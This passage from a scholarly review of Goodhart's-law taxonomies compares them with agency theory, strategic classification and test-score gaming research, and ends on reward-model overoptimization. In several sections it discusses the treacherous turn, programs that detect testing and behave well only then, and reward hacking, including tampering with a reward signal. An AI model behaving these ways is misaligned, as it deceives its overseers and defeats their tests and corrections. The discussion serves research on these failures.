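Models with several tasks fixed this. Suppose a salesperson puts effort a₁ into winning new customers and a₂ into looking after existing ones. A unit of either is worth 1 to the firm, so her work is worth a₁ + a₂. The effort costs her ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit of either is harder than the last. The firm can count new customers but cannot measure how well she treats existing ones, so it pays her a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of a₁.

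She wins new customers until another unit would cost her more than b, which gives a₁ = b, and she sets a₂ = 0. The surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is b − b²/2, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when b = 1. If the firm could reward both efforts at a rate of 1, she would supply one unit of each, and the surplus would be 2 − 1 = 1. Without a measure of the second effort, she and the firm can get at most half of that surplus.

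Although the measure is badly distorted, the firm should still pay the full bonus. The employee would neglect the old customers however large the bonus was, so cutting it would only mean fewer new customers.

In the general version that Gibbons presents, the value is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, each with some noise. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

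The cobra story fits this formula. Let a₁ be hunting wild cobras and a₂ breeding them. The government values only hunting but counts all dead snakes, so its measure is a₁ + a₂. If it offers a bounty of 1, the full value of killing a wild cobra, people supply one unit of hunting and one of breeding. The hunting is worth 1 and the effort costs 1, so the surplus is zero. The best bounty is 0.5, which yields a surplus of 0.25. If some bred snakes escape and do harm, the bounty should be lower still.

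| Case | Value | Measure | Best bonus | Surplus | Surplus with perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected customers | a₁ + a₂ | a₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmless breeding | a₁ | a₁ + a₂ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Somewhat harmful breeding | a₁ − a₂/2 | a₁ + a₂ | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Very harmful breeding | a₁ − a₂ | a₁ + a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant measure | a₁ | a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

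The size of the distortion depends on the angle between two arrows, one representing the weights in the value, (f₁, f₂), and the other the weights in the measure, (g₁, g₂). If no weight is negative, the best bonus achieves a share of the possible surplus equal to the squared cosine of that angle. The share is half at 45 degrees, as in the first two rows, and three-quarters at 30 degrees.

Gibbons credits the economist George Baker with using this model to show that a measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions, not if it is highly correlated with the goal, as people tend to assume. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose pay depends on them has no reason to make investments that pay off later. Baker (2002), *Distortion and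 Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, accordingly describes a measure by two separate parameters, its distortion and its risk.

As with the teacher who adds 2 to every mark, the correlation can persist while progress toward the goal gets worse. If the business cycle moves both figures far more than any manager can, a manager who stops investing for the future will hardly change the correlation between them, but the firm will still lose money.

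### When to pay no bonus

Gibbons notes that his cost function rules out the important case in which tasks compete for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) made that case central in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

Their main example was a dispute about paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could drill the basic skills in the tests. These opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

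Suppose a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, t₁, which the tests measure perfectly, and higher-order thinking, t₂, which nobody can measure. A unit of either is worth 1. Her cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂. The last two terms mean that she enjoys teaching up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus. If k is positive, the tasks compete, because work on one makes the other more tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula then gives a best bonus of 1 − k. With k = 0.5:

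| Bonus | Basic skills | Higher-order thinking | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 on test scores | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 on test scores | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 on each, if both were measurable | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The full bonus triples the effort on basic skills but leaves the school no better off than with no bonus. If k is −0.5, meaning that teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the best bonus is 1.5, more than basic skills are worth in themselves. If higher-order thinking is worth 3 instead of 1 and k is 0.5, the formula gives a bonus of −0.5, which is a penalty for good scores. That would not work because a teacher can easily get her class to do badly. The school should therefore pay no bonus, even though its test is perfectly accurate.

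Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive, while commercial clients often do. Suppose the job is worthless if the builder ignores quality, the homeowner can't measure quality, and each hour spent on speed is an hour taken from quality. The builder will then respond to any bonus for speed by attending only to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This works because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and doesn't care how he divides it, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. Commercial construction is more standardized, so the client can monitor quality and safely reward speed.

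Besides weakening bonuses, an employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable tasks to another, then pay a strong bonus only to the first. She can restrict competing activities, for example by forbidding a salesperson to sell other firms' products. She can also rely partly on judgement. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for its piece rates, bases about half of a worker's pay on the supervisor's opinion of his cooperation, innovation and dependability. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) found that more accurate objective measures can sometimes justify putting more weight on such opinions. Better measures make the working relationship more valuable, so the firm has less reason to ruin it by withholding a promised bonus.

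Economists have also studied Garrabrant's remedy of secrecy. An agent who doesn't know which task will earn her more has less reason to neglect either, but she bears more risk, so secrecy is worthwhile only in some cases.

The theory's empirical record is mixed. According to Prendergast (1999), multitask models predict that complex jobs typically lack explicit performance pay, because people in such jobs have many chances to shift effort. Simple jobs should offer fewer such chances, and Edward Lazear (2000) found that output rose when a company that installed car windshields switched from salaries to piece rates. But Baker (2000) conceded that agency theory had not predicted very well which employees get strong incentives. The older claim that firms use weaker incentives where luck matters more also has little support, as Prendergast discussed in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*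 (2002).

Even so, the theory is far more useful to a decision-maker than the taxonomy. Someone who knows only the adversarial subtypes could foresee that a bounty may lead people to breed cobras, but could not work out whether to halve the bounty or abolish it. She also might not realize that the firm with the neglected customers should leave its bonus unchanged.

### Spam filters that expect an answer

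Machine learning researchers faced their own version of the problem in spam filtering. A standard classifier relies on future cases resembling those it was trained on, but spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated this as a game. In their model, a spammer can change the features of a message at a cost, and the filter's designer works out which changes the spammer would find worth making and adjusts the filter in advance. In their experiments, this filter greatly outperformed one trained in the usual way.

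Moritz Hardt and colleagues extended the idea in 2016 to people who seek a good decision from an algorithm, and called it strategic classification. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose true score is at least 5. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and inflating her score by a point costs her 1. If the lender announces a cutoff of 5, everyone with a true score of 4 or more gets a loan. If it announces 6, only applicants with a true score of at least 5 get loans, but those between 5 and 6 have to pay to inflate their scores even though they already deserve a loan. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician makes the same kind of correction by subtracting the expected inflation from every prediction. The correction fails if applicants' costs differ. If some can inflate their scores by two points for the same cost, no single cutoff is right for both groups.

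Hardt and colleagues wrote in their abstract that financial policymakers know the problem as Goodhart's law. So by the time Garrabrant posted his taxonomy, machine learning already had a formal theory of adversarial Goodhart that used Goodhart's name. Unlike Garrabrant's advice, the theory implies that a lender who can predict the manipulation doesn't have to keep the cutoff secret.

### An adversary that nobody hired

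In all of these models, the adversary exists before the metric does. The salesperson, the cobra breeder and the spammer already have their own goals when someone offers them a reward or gets in their way. In two examples from Garrabrant's post, the optimization itself produces the adversary. These examples are the best candidates for something new in the adversarial category.

The first is the treacherous turn, which Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. Developers might test an AI system in a closed environment and release it if it behaves well. Bostrom pointed out that a system with harmful goals would also behave well while it was weak, because its developers would otherwise shut it down or change it, and would pursue its own goals once it was strong enough. In Garrabrant's terms, the developers' goal is a system that does what people want forever. Their proxy is doing what people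 want during training, when the system lacks the power to take over. The system's own goal is whatever it would do with that power.

The second example is an argument that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published in 2016. It concerns the universal prior, an idealized prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight.

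Christiano argued that some short programs would simulate whole universes, and that intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make decisions. They could then make their universe's output match that person's data until an important decision came up, and mispredict at that moment to influence it. Their program would keep all its weight until then because it would have made no errors. It might even be shorter than a program that predicted correctly throughout, because that program has to specify exactly which stream of data it is predicting, while the beings can work out which streams are worth influencing.

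Here, accurate prediction so far is a proxy for the goal of accurate prediction forever. No computer can run the universal prior, so it is unclear how much of the argument applies to practical systems.

Economists could easily have expressed part of the first example, and Joel Sobel's "A Theory of Credibility" (1985) essentially does. In it, a decision-maker relies on an informant without knowing whether he is a friend or an enemy. An enemy tells the truth for a while to build trust, then lies when the stakes are high enough. Employers face the same problem during probation. A thief who can steal 1 this month or 100 after she gets the keys will behave this month. If a tenth of new employees are thieves, a tenth of those who pass probation will be thieves too, so the employer learns nothing from their good behaviour.

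Standard agency theory takes that tenth and the thieves' preferences as given. A principal can sometimes choose among agents. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), for example, models a firm that reduces the distortion from an imperfect measure by its choice of manager, but the model takes the managers and their characters as given. Some economists do study how institutions change people's preferences, as Samuel Bowles did in a 1998 survey, but that is a different literature from the theory of optimal bonuses. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an incentive modifies the agent's goal, but their formula also starts with an agent who already had a goal.

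Suppose developers search through a million candidate programs. Ten work as intended, 1,000 are impostors that pursue other goals but detect when they are being tested and behave as intended during the test, and the rest are mediocre. A program picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being an impostor. If the developers keep only programs with perfect scores, that chance rises to 99%, because 1,000 of the 1,010 remaining programs are impostors. The example shows how a search can give developers an adversary they did not have before. The numbers are invented, though, and the result depends on whether a realistic search would find more impostors than programs that work as intended.

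The arithmetic is ordinary, and an employer who hires by interview can fill her firm with charming frauds in the same way. Agency theory lacked the claim that this is also a concern when searching among programs, where no one has applied intending to deceive. I think Garrabrant's examples go beyond the economics in that respect.

Garrabrant's AI examples didn't go beyond Bostrom and Christiano. Bostrom had described both the test and why a hostile system would pass it, and Christiano had explained how a prediction method could give weight to hypotheses that have their own purposes. Yudkowsky had also described the general case in 2016, calling it "optimization daemons". His example was natural selection, which optimized for reproduction and produced human beings, who have their own goals and use contraception. Garrabrant's contribution was to put these cases in the same category as an employee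 who games a performance review.

That grouping is useful mainly for what it implies about remedies. Most of the economists' remedies work through pay, which an employer can usually assume her staff want. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency theory and the law of agency to analyse AI systems that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Kolt finds that agency theory describes the problems well, including hidden information and doubtful loyalty, but argues that its usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

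Garrabrant expected secrecy to fail against a superintelligent adversary. His only other suggestion, which he stressed was not a good plan, was to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary would have no room to add anything. Suppose someone who wants to reach Mars asks a search process for a good plan. An adversary within the search might propose a plan that includes building a superintelligence. If she asks only for the fastest possible route, any plan with such an addition may be slower than one without it. But the fastest route may involve acceleration that no human could survive, so avoiding adversarial Goodhart this way can cause extremal Goodhart.

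The remedy for extremal Goodhart is to optimize the proxy less strongly, but under adversarial Goodhart this may give an adversary more opportunity to exploit it. Agency theory does not supply this inference, which requires considering both categories together. Garrabrant also noted that strong optimization may help an adversary, because the few cases with extreme proxy values are easier to manipulate than all the ordinary ones. The post doesn't resolve which effect is larger.

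The 2018 paper's account of the adversarial type omits the taxonomy's most original examples, the treacherous turn and the universal prior. Manheim and Garrabrant cite *Superintelligence* there only for AI alignment in general, and in all their adversarial models a regulator faces an agent who is already present.

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics*, published in a journal in 2019, extended the category in a different direction, to systems in which several agents optimize at once. It distinguishes five kinds of failure. In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate, and in coordination failures they miss a chance to cooperate. Adversarial misalignment carries over from the earlier paper. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding another agent false or selected data, and goal co-option means tampering directly with the system that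 holds another agent's goal. Game theorists had long studied the first three under other names. The last is harder to express in a standard model of incentives, where an agent can change what another agent earns or believes but not what that agent wants.

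## Evaluation research and whether the grouping was new

By 2017 each of the four categories had a counterpart in some older field, so the case for the taxonomy's originality rests mostly on Garrabrant's decision to group them. But people who evaluate schools, hospitals, police forces and other public services had been listing the ways measures fail since the 1950s.

### Campbell's law and its predecessors

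V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" includes the case of an employment agency that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. They held plenty of interviews but spent too little time finding people jobs. Ridgway sorted his cases by whether the organization used one measure, several measures, or several combined into a single score. This grouping is useful to a manager choosing a system, but two organizations that each use one measure can fail for unrelated reasons.

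E. F. Lindquist, an early designer of school achievement tests, had described the problem in statistical terms five years earlier. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes his warning that the widespread and continued use of a test tends to reduce its correlation with the abilities it stands for, because teachers begin to teach whatever the test measures. Lindquist's warning came 24 years before Goodhart and describes most of what Manheim and Garrabrant mean by a Goodhart effect.

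Donald Campbell discussed a wider range of problems in a 1969 essay, "Reforms as Experiments". In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, and the governor ordered a crackdown on speeding. The next year the toll was 284, and he credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that the governor had acted because 1955 was an unusually bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway through regression to the mean. The essay also discusses changes in record-keeping. Recorded petty thefts in Chicago jumped after a reforming police chief took over, apparently because officers began to record them more fully.

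Campbell then connected regression with gaming. He ironically advised the "trapped administrator", an official who needs good results whether or not her programme works, to start it in the worst place in the worst year. Suppose half the variation in accidents between towns is lasting and half is luck. A town with 20 more accidents than average this year can expect only 10 more than average next year, so an official who starts a programme there can claim to have prevented 10 accidents even if it had no effect.

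Campbell stated what is now called Campbell's law in a 1976 paper on assessing planned social change. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's version has no equivalent of the claim about distortion. In one of Campbell's examples, police offered burglars leniency in return for extra confessions, which raised the share of crimes counted as solved but corrupted both the statistics and the justice system. In another, a company in Texarkana whose fee depended on pupils' test results taught them the answers to the test questions.

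Campbell wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments, and worried that officials with a stake in the result would spoil the evidence. Goodhart was writing about a different setting, in which the Bank of England wanted a stable equation. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that Campbell's law arguably came first, citing Jeffery Rodamar, who traces versions of it to 1969.

### Gains that appeared on only one test

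Researchers could check these warnings once American states and cities began to reward and punish schools for test results. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should also do better on a second mathematics test that has no consequences.

From 1996–97, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils met national norms in reading, and its staff could lose their jobs if it failed to improve. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics to move up. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, followed individual pupils' records and compared Chicago with its own earlier trend and with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. On the test that counted, the policy raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. Scores on a state test that the policy did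 not use showed no comparable jump. Once Jacob allowed for earlier trends, the estimated effect on the state test was slightly negative.

In mathematics, pupils improved most on questions about computation and number concepts, which the city's test emphasized, and little if at all on estimation, interpreting data and multi-step problems. In reading, they improved most on questions near the end of the test, which suggests that they kept trying longer. Schools also placed more children in special education, which kept many of them out of the published results. If a school's 100 pupils average 50 and it excludes ten who average 20, its average rises to 53.3 even though no pupil has learned more.

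The comparison is imperfect. Before 1995 the state test was the one that mattered, because newspapers ranked schools by it. Teachers may then have moved effort from the state test to the other one, in which case the flat state scores understate what pupils learned.

Texas had a similar discrepancy. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a national sample of pupils and has no consequences for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations on NAEP and by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the racial or ethnic group.

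Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test was almost unrelated to its average on another mathematics test (a correlation of 0.02), although the correlation among individual pupils was 0.46. This pattern would make sense if some schools drilled their pupils for the state test much more than others, because drilling a whole school raises its average but does not much change which of its pupils score highest. Klein and colleagues did not observe the drilling, and they warned that the 20 schools did not represent Texas.

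Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. Over the programme's first two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP.

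Pupils can still learn something under such schemes. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a committee's review of studies of American incentive programmes for schools. The committee found an average gain of about 0.08 standard deviations on NAEP, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. This was much smaller than the gain suggested by the high-stakes scores in Texas or Kentucky.

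Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke published a general test for this kind of distortion in 2008. The test compares how well a measure tracks the true goal before and after rewards depend on it. If the relation weakens, the measure is distorted. They studied American job-training centres, which the government rewarded according to how many trainees had jobs on the day they left the programme. The centres had some choice about that day, and Courty and Marschke had found in earlier work that the centres timed it to improve their results.

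For example, suppose a centre's result is the true benefit of its training plus luck, and each has a variance of 1. An extra point in the result then predicts half a point of benefit. Once rewards begin, centres time their trainees' exits to raise their results, and some do this better than others. Suppose these differences are independent of benefit and luck, and add a variance of 2. An extra point now predicts only a quarter of a point of benefit. Courty and Marschke found signs of distortion in the job-training data. But if gaming raised every centre's result by the same amount, the relation between result and benefit would not change, and the test would not detect the gaming.

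### What teachers and hospital managers do

Evaluation researchers also classified the behaviour behind such figures. In *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, the economist Peter Smith listed eight harmful side effects, drawing on British public services and the Soviet economy. Goddard and Smith (2001) gave short definitions of these in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* and added a ninth, complacency.

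Many of Goddard and Smith's examples come from British hospitals. When the government set a target for emergency patients to see someone within five minutes, some hospitals employed a "hello" nurse, who greeted each patient in time and did little else. Goddard and Smith call this measure fixation, which means pursuing success as measured rather than as intended. They use "gaming" in a narrower sense than most writers, to mean holding back now to get an easier target later. For example, family doctors might prescribe few cheap generic drugs in the year that sets their baseline.

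Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, classified teachers' responses to high-stakes tests into seven types. Three are what the government hopes for: more teaching time, harder work and better methods. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Koretz later treated alignment as part of reallocation.

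Reallocation means moving effort towards the content a test covers. Suppose four topics matter equally but the test always covers the same two, and a class has mastered 50% of each. The teacher moves time to the tested topics, so mastery rises to 70% in those two and falls to 30% in the others. The test score rises from 50% to 70%, but mastery of the whole subject is still 50%. The test measures its two topics correctly, and the only error is treating its score as a measure of all four.

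Coaching exploits incidental features of the test, so even the score on a single topic becomes misleading. One test-preparation book advised pupils to memorize common sets of whole-number side lengths for right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5, which lets them answer questions on Pythagoras' theorem without understanding it. Predictable questions make this easy, and in New York's eighth-grade tests, 11 of the 12 questions on one standard about percentages took one of two forms.

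Test designers can discourage reallocation by varying which topics appear, and coaching by varying how the questions look. Koretz notes that both changes have a drawback, because keeping questions similar from year to year reduces random error in the measurement of progress. Designers had made tests more consistent, which made them more precise but also easier to exploit. In Garrabrant's terms, a remedy for regressional Goodhart had made adversarial Goodhart worse, and Koretz explained this two years before the taxonomy existed.

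*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts a 2006 article on England's health targets, in which Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood distinguished three forms of gaming familiar from Soviet factories. Managers beat the target only slightly, in case planners raise it (the ratchet effect). Results bunch around the target (the threshold effect). Managers hit targets by sacrificing things that nobody measures (output distortion). English hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside and turned stretchers into "beds" by putting them in hallways. Official figures showed that 90% of emergency patients waited less than four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had.

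Bevan and Hood also pointed out that using targets assumes both that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole and that people won't game the measures. This comes close to separating failures of measurement from failures caused by an agent.

The table compares Smith's and Koretz's categories with Garrabrant's.

| Category | What happens | Closest type in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
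| Tunnel vision (Smith) | Staff neglect whatever nobody measures | Adversarial |
| Suboptimization (Smith) | A department meets its own target at the expense of the whole organization | Adversarial |
| Myopia (Smith) | Staff neglect benefits that will show up years later | Adversarial |
| Measure fixation (Smith) | A hospital hires a "hello" nurse | Adversarial, by a causal route |
| Misrepresentation (Smith) | Staff massage or falsify figures | Adversarial, by a causal route |
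| Gaming (Smith) | Managers hold back to get an easier target next year | None |
| Misinterpretation (Smith) | Officials blame a hospital for having sicker patients | None, unless someone uses the figures to select or intervene |
| Ossification (Smith) | A clinic keeps an old method because the measure rewards it | None |
| Complacency (Goddard and Smith) | An average hospital stops trying to improve | None |
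| Reallocation and alignment (Koretz) | Teachers favour tested topics | Adversarial |
| Coaching (Koretz) | Teachers exploit the form of the questions | Adversarial, by a causal route |
| Cheating (Koretz) | Teachers alter answers | Adversarial, by a causal route |
| More, harder or better teaching (Koretz) | Pupils learn more | None, because the measure works |

Nearly everything that fits Garrabrant's four categories falls into just one of them. Gaming in Smith's sense fits none of them, because the manager keeps the metric low, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's agents always want it high. Their formula, in which an incentive adds the metric to the agent's goal, does not account for effects on the following year.

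However, neither Smith nor Koretz has a category for regressional or extremal Goodhart, or for a decision-maker whose own mistake about causation makes the proxy fail. Their task was narrower, because a ministry that publishes hospital figures mainly wants to know how hospitals will respond to them.

### Bleach down the drain

AI researchers had begun their own lists by 2016. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Dario Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, the system may see only part of the world, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. A complicated system has more bugs to exploit. A learned model that scores abstract qualities may be easy to fool. The score may reinforce itself, as when popular advertisements get larger type and become more popular still.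 The system may be able to tamper with the machinery that computes its reward.

The remaining source was Goodhart's law. The example is a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is causal Goodhart, because cleaning causes bleach use and not the reverse. It is only a thought experiment, but it is a good AI example of causal Goodhart, and Garrabrant, writing 18 months later, could not think of one.

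Amodei and colleagues also proposed remedies, including a cap on the reward and ways to stop a system from learning how its reward works. These resemble Garrabrant's advice to stop short of the extreme and to keep the proxy secret. However, they offered their remedies for reward hacking in general, without matching one to each source.

Yudkowsky came closer to the idea behind the taxonomy. In an online encyclopedia entry from about 2016, he coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. He argued that a powerful system that optimizes a proxy will in effect select the cases where the proxy is higher than the goal, even if exploiting errors is not its objective.

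Suppose a system ranks a million plans and scores nearly all of them correctly, but gives 100 mediocre plans 50 points too many. If the best of the other plans is less than 50 points better than those mediocre ones, the system will choose one of the 100. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds whatever caused the errors, but Garrabrant's categories matter once somebody asks about the cause. If the extra points are noise, scoring the plans again will expose them. If the plans are so unusual that the scoring rule does not apply, scoring them again with the same rule won't help, and the system should stay with more familiar plans. If someone planted the errors, the designers also need to find out who did it and whether they can repeat it.

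Garrabrant called an earlier version of his taxonomy *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. "Goodhart's Curse" was Yudkowsky's term, so Garrabrant was subdividing a category that Yudkowsky had already named.

Manheim had also written about the subject before he worked with Garrabrant. His 2016 essays on the blog Ribbonfarm include "Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard" and "Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals". They deal mainly with organizations, where simple measures crowd out complicated or vague goals. He later listed vague goals among his four causes of bad metrics.

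### Four reasons to call the grouping new

The case for crediting Garrabrant with a new grouping is that he sorted failures by mechanism, included failures that involve no cheating, separated selection from intervention, and gave each type its own remedy.

Sorting by mechanism was not new. Smith (1995) had already sorted his eight side effects by cause. He traced some to a conflict between the goals of staff and those of the organization, and others to the difficulty of measuring what public services do. He attributed misinterpretation and gaming to the controller's inability to process the data correctly, and ossification to an inability to respond to new circumstances. Koretz and his colleagues likewise separated coaching from reallocation because the two inflate scores in different ways.

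Earlier lists also included failures that involve no cheating. In Campbell's example, the Connecticut governor fooled himself about speeding, and Yudkowsky's Goodhart's Curse can operate without anyone cheating. Both writers also put statistical selection and the corruption of measures under one heading before 2017. Campbell did so in 1969, although he was writing about how people misjudge reforms, not building a theory of optimization. Yudkowsky did so for AI in 2016, deliberately and explicitly.

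The separation of selection from intervention has a better claim to being new. Econometricians had long distinguished the two, but none of the older lists of failing measures uses the distinction to sort its entries. Goddard and Smith advise managers to treat indicators as "can-openers" that prompt further investigation, and not to rely on them only for control, because a figure alone doesn't show why a hospital did well or badly. Garrabrant's distinction concerns a different mistake, such as pouring water into a rain gauge.

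Goddard and Smith had a more elaborate scheme of remedies than Garrabrant. They set eleven techniques against their list of nine side effects and marked where each technique helps and where it does harm. Yearly targets for improvement, for example, counter complacency but encourage managers to hold back. Smith had already suggested in 1995 that the controller might keep staff uncertain about which indicator would count, a mild form of Garrabrant's remedy of secrecy. These schemes include no advice on how hard to optimize, which is where the remedies for regressional and extremal Goodhart conflict.

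Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper leaves out most of the remedies in the original post. Manheim organized the problems differently when he later discussed remedies at length, including secrecy, randomization, using several measures and choosing the measure afterwards. This suggests that people can match remedies to problems without these four categories.

The taxonomy seems new in a narrower sense, since no earlier list appears to contain all four types or to use both of the distinctions that make the taxonomy useful in practice: noise versus extrapolation, and selection versus intervention. Each distinction was old, and so was the idea that statistical selection and gaming belong together.

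### Does the grouping hold together?

A new grouping is of little use if it is arbitrary. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* expresses doubt that the regressional type is Goodhart's law at all. It also objects to the grouping because Garrabrant defines three of the types statistically but the adversarial type by who is acting, and because the adversarial type seems too broad to be useful.

The critic later accepted the mixed definitions, having decided that nobody could realistically do better, but noted that they make it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The categories do overlap. Once the job-training centres start to time their trainees' exits, the failure is adversarial in origin, but it looks regressional in the data, because someone who has to choose a centre can treat the extra variation exactly like noise and discount it by Kelley's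 formula.

In his reply to the critic, Manheim admitted that the adversarial type was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also pointed to the main claim of his later paper on multi-agent systems, that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, which is a separate question from what type of failure it is, and the taxonomy is better drawn as a grid.

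| What goes wrong | The decision-maker causes it | Another agent causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection picks up noise | A governor acts after an unusually bad year and credits himself with the recovery | An official picks the worst town so that its figures will improve |
| The proxy reaches unfamiliar values | A farmer buys the wettest land on the market | A scout with a bonus for height recruits a man of 8'11" |
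| Someone acts on the proxy without improving the goal | A teacher dictates answers to see her class do well | A teacher does the same to earn a bonus |

The row can indicate how to correct or limit the use of the measure, and the column shows whether anyone's incentives need to change. The grid allows a case to be both adversarial and regressional. But it has only three mechanisms, which weakens the claim that Garrabrant found four. The boundary between noise and extrapolation also remains unclear.

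The complaint about breadth still stands, although the critic came to accept "adversarial" as a good category that needs subdividing. One of the critic's proposals separates rewards whose highest point is in the wrong place from rewards that give people a local incentive to move in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a country taxes all of a person's income at 10% if she earns up to 50,000 and at 15% if she earns more. At 50,000 she keeps 45,000. If she earns one more unit, she keeps about 42,500, and she has to earn roughly 52,900 to keep 45,000 again. The government may be happy for her to earn much more, but the step in the schedule gives her an incentive to stop at 50,000.

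Bevan and Hood would have recognized this as a threshold effect. The critic also asked whether executives who inflate reported earnings to collect bonuses belong in the same category as an AI system that tampers with its own reward signal. Smith's term for the executives' behaviour was misrepresentation, which he distinguished from measure fixation, in which the figures are true but useless. Manheim correctly objected that not all failures with several agents involve an employer and an employee, since some are tragedies of the commons, in which many users ruin a shared resource. But for the many cases where one person sets a target and another has to meet it, Smith and Koretz had already divided the adversarial category more finely than Garrabrant or Manheim did.

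## What the taxonomy and its rivals predicted about AI systems

Even a grouping of old ideas would have contributed something new if it helped people predict what would happen. Garrabrant and his co-authors made several claims about AI systems before most of the relevant experiments were done, and some were specific enough to turn out wrong.

### Six claims on record by 2019

Garrabrant made the first four claims in the table in 2017. Demski and Garrabrant added the other two in 2019.

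| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Regressional effects are the mildest | Pure noise in a proxy that wipes out the gains from selection |
| Stopping short of the extreme limits extremal effects | A goal that gets no better when the system optimizes less |
| Causal errors are rare in AI and easy to avoid | AI systems that keep making them |
| Secrecy about the proxy will not hold against a far more capable adversary | Such an adversary failing to find a hidden measure |
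| Extremal failures are sharp and often come without warning | A slow decline that starts early |
| As optimization gets stronger, the types appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial | A later type that shows up under weak optimization |

The theorems on heavy-tailed noise by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Thomas and Kwa already qualify the first claim, so no AI experiment is needed to do so. The second claim is why engineers use trust regions. The fourth is a warning about a remedy that Smith had already suggested.

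The last claim is the most distinctive, since none of the older theories ranks these failures by the strength of optimization. Demski and Garrabrant gave two reasons for putting the adversarial type last. An adversary doesn't want to start manipulating until the tests are over, and a system's own search can't produce an adversary until it is powerful enough to find one. But they didn't provide a way to measure the strength of optimization, which the claim needs.

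### A gold model in place of people

Companies that train chatbots often ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for the goal, human judgement. By 2022 developers had often seen the answers get worse while the scores kept rising, but few had measured the effect carefully, because paying people to judge enough answers is expensive.

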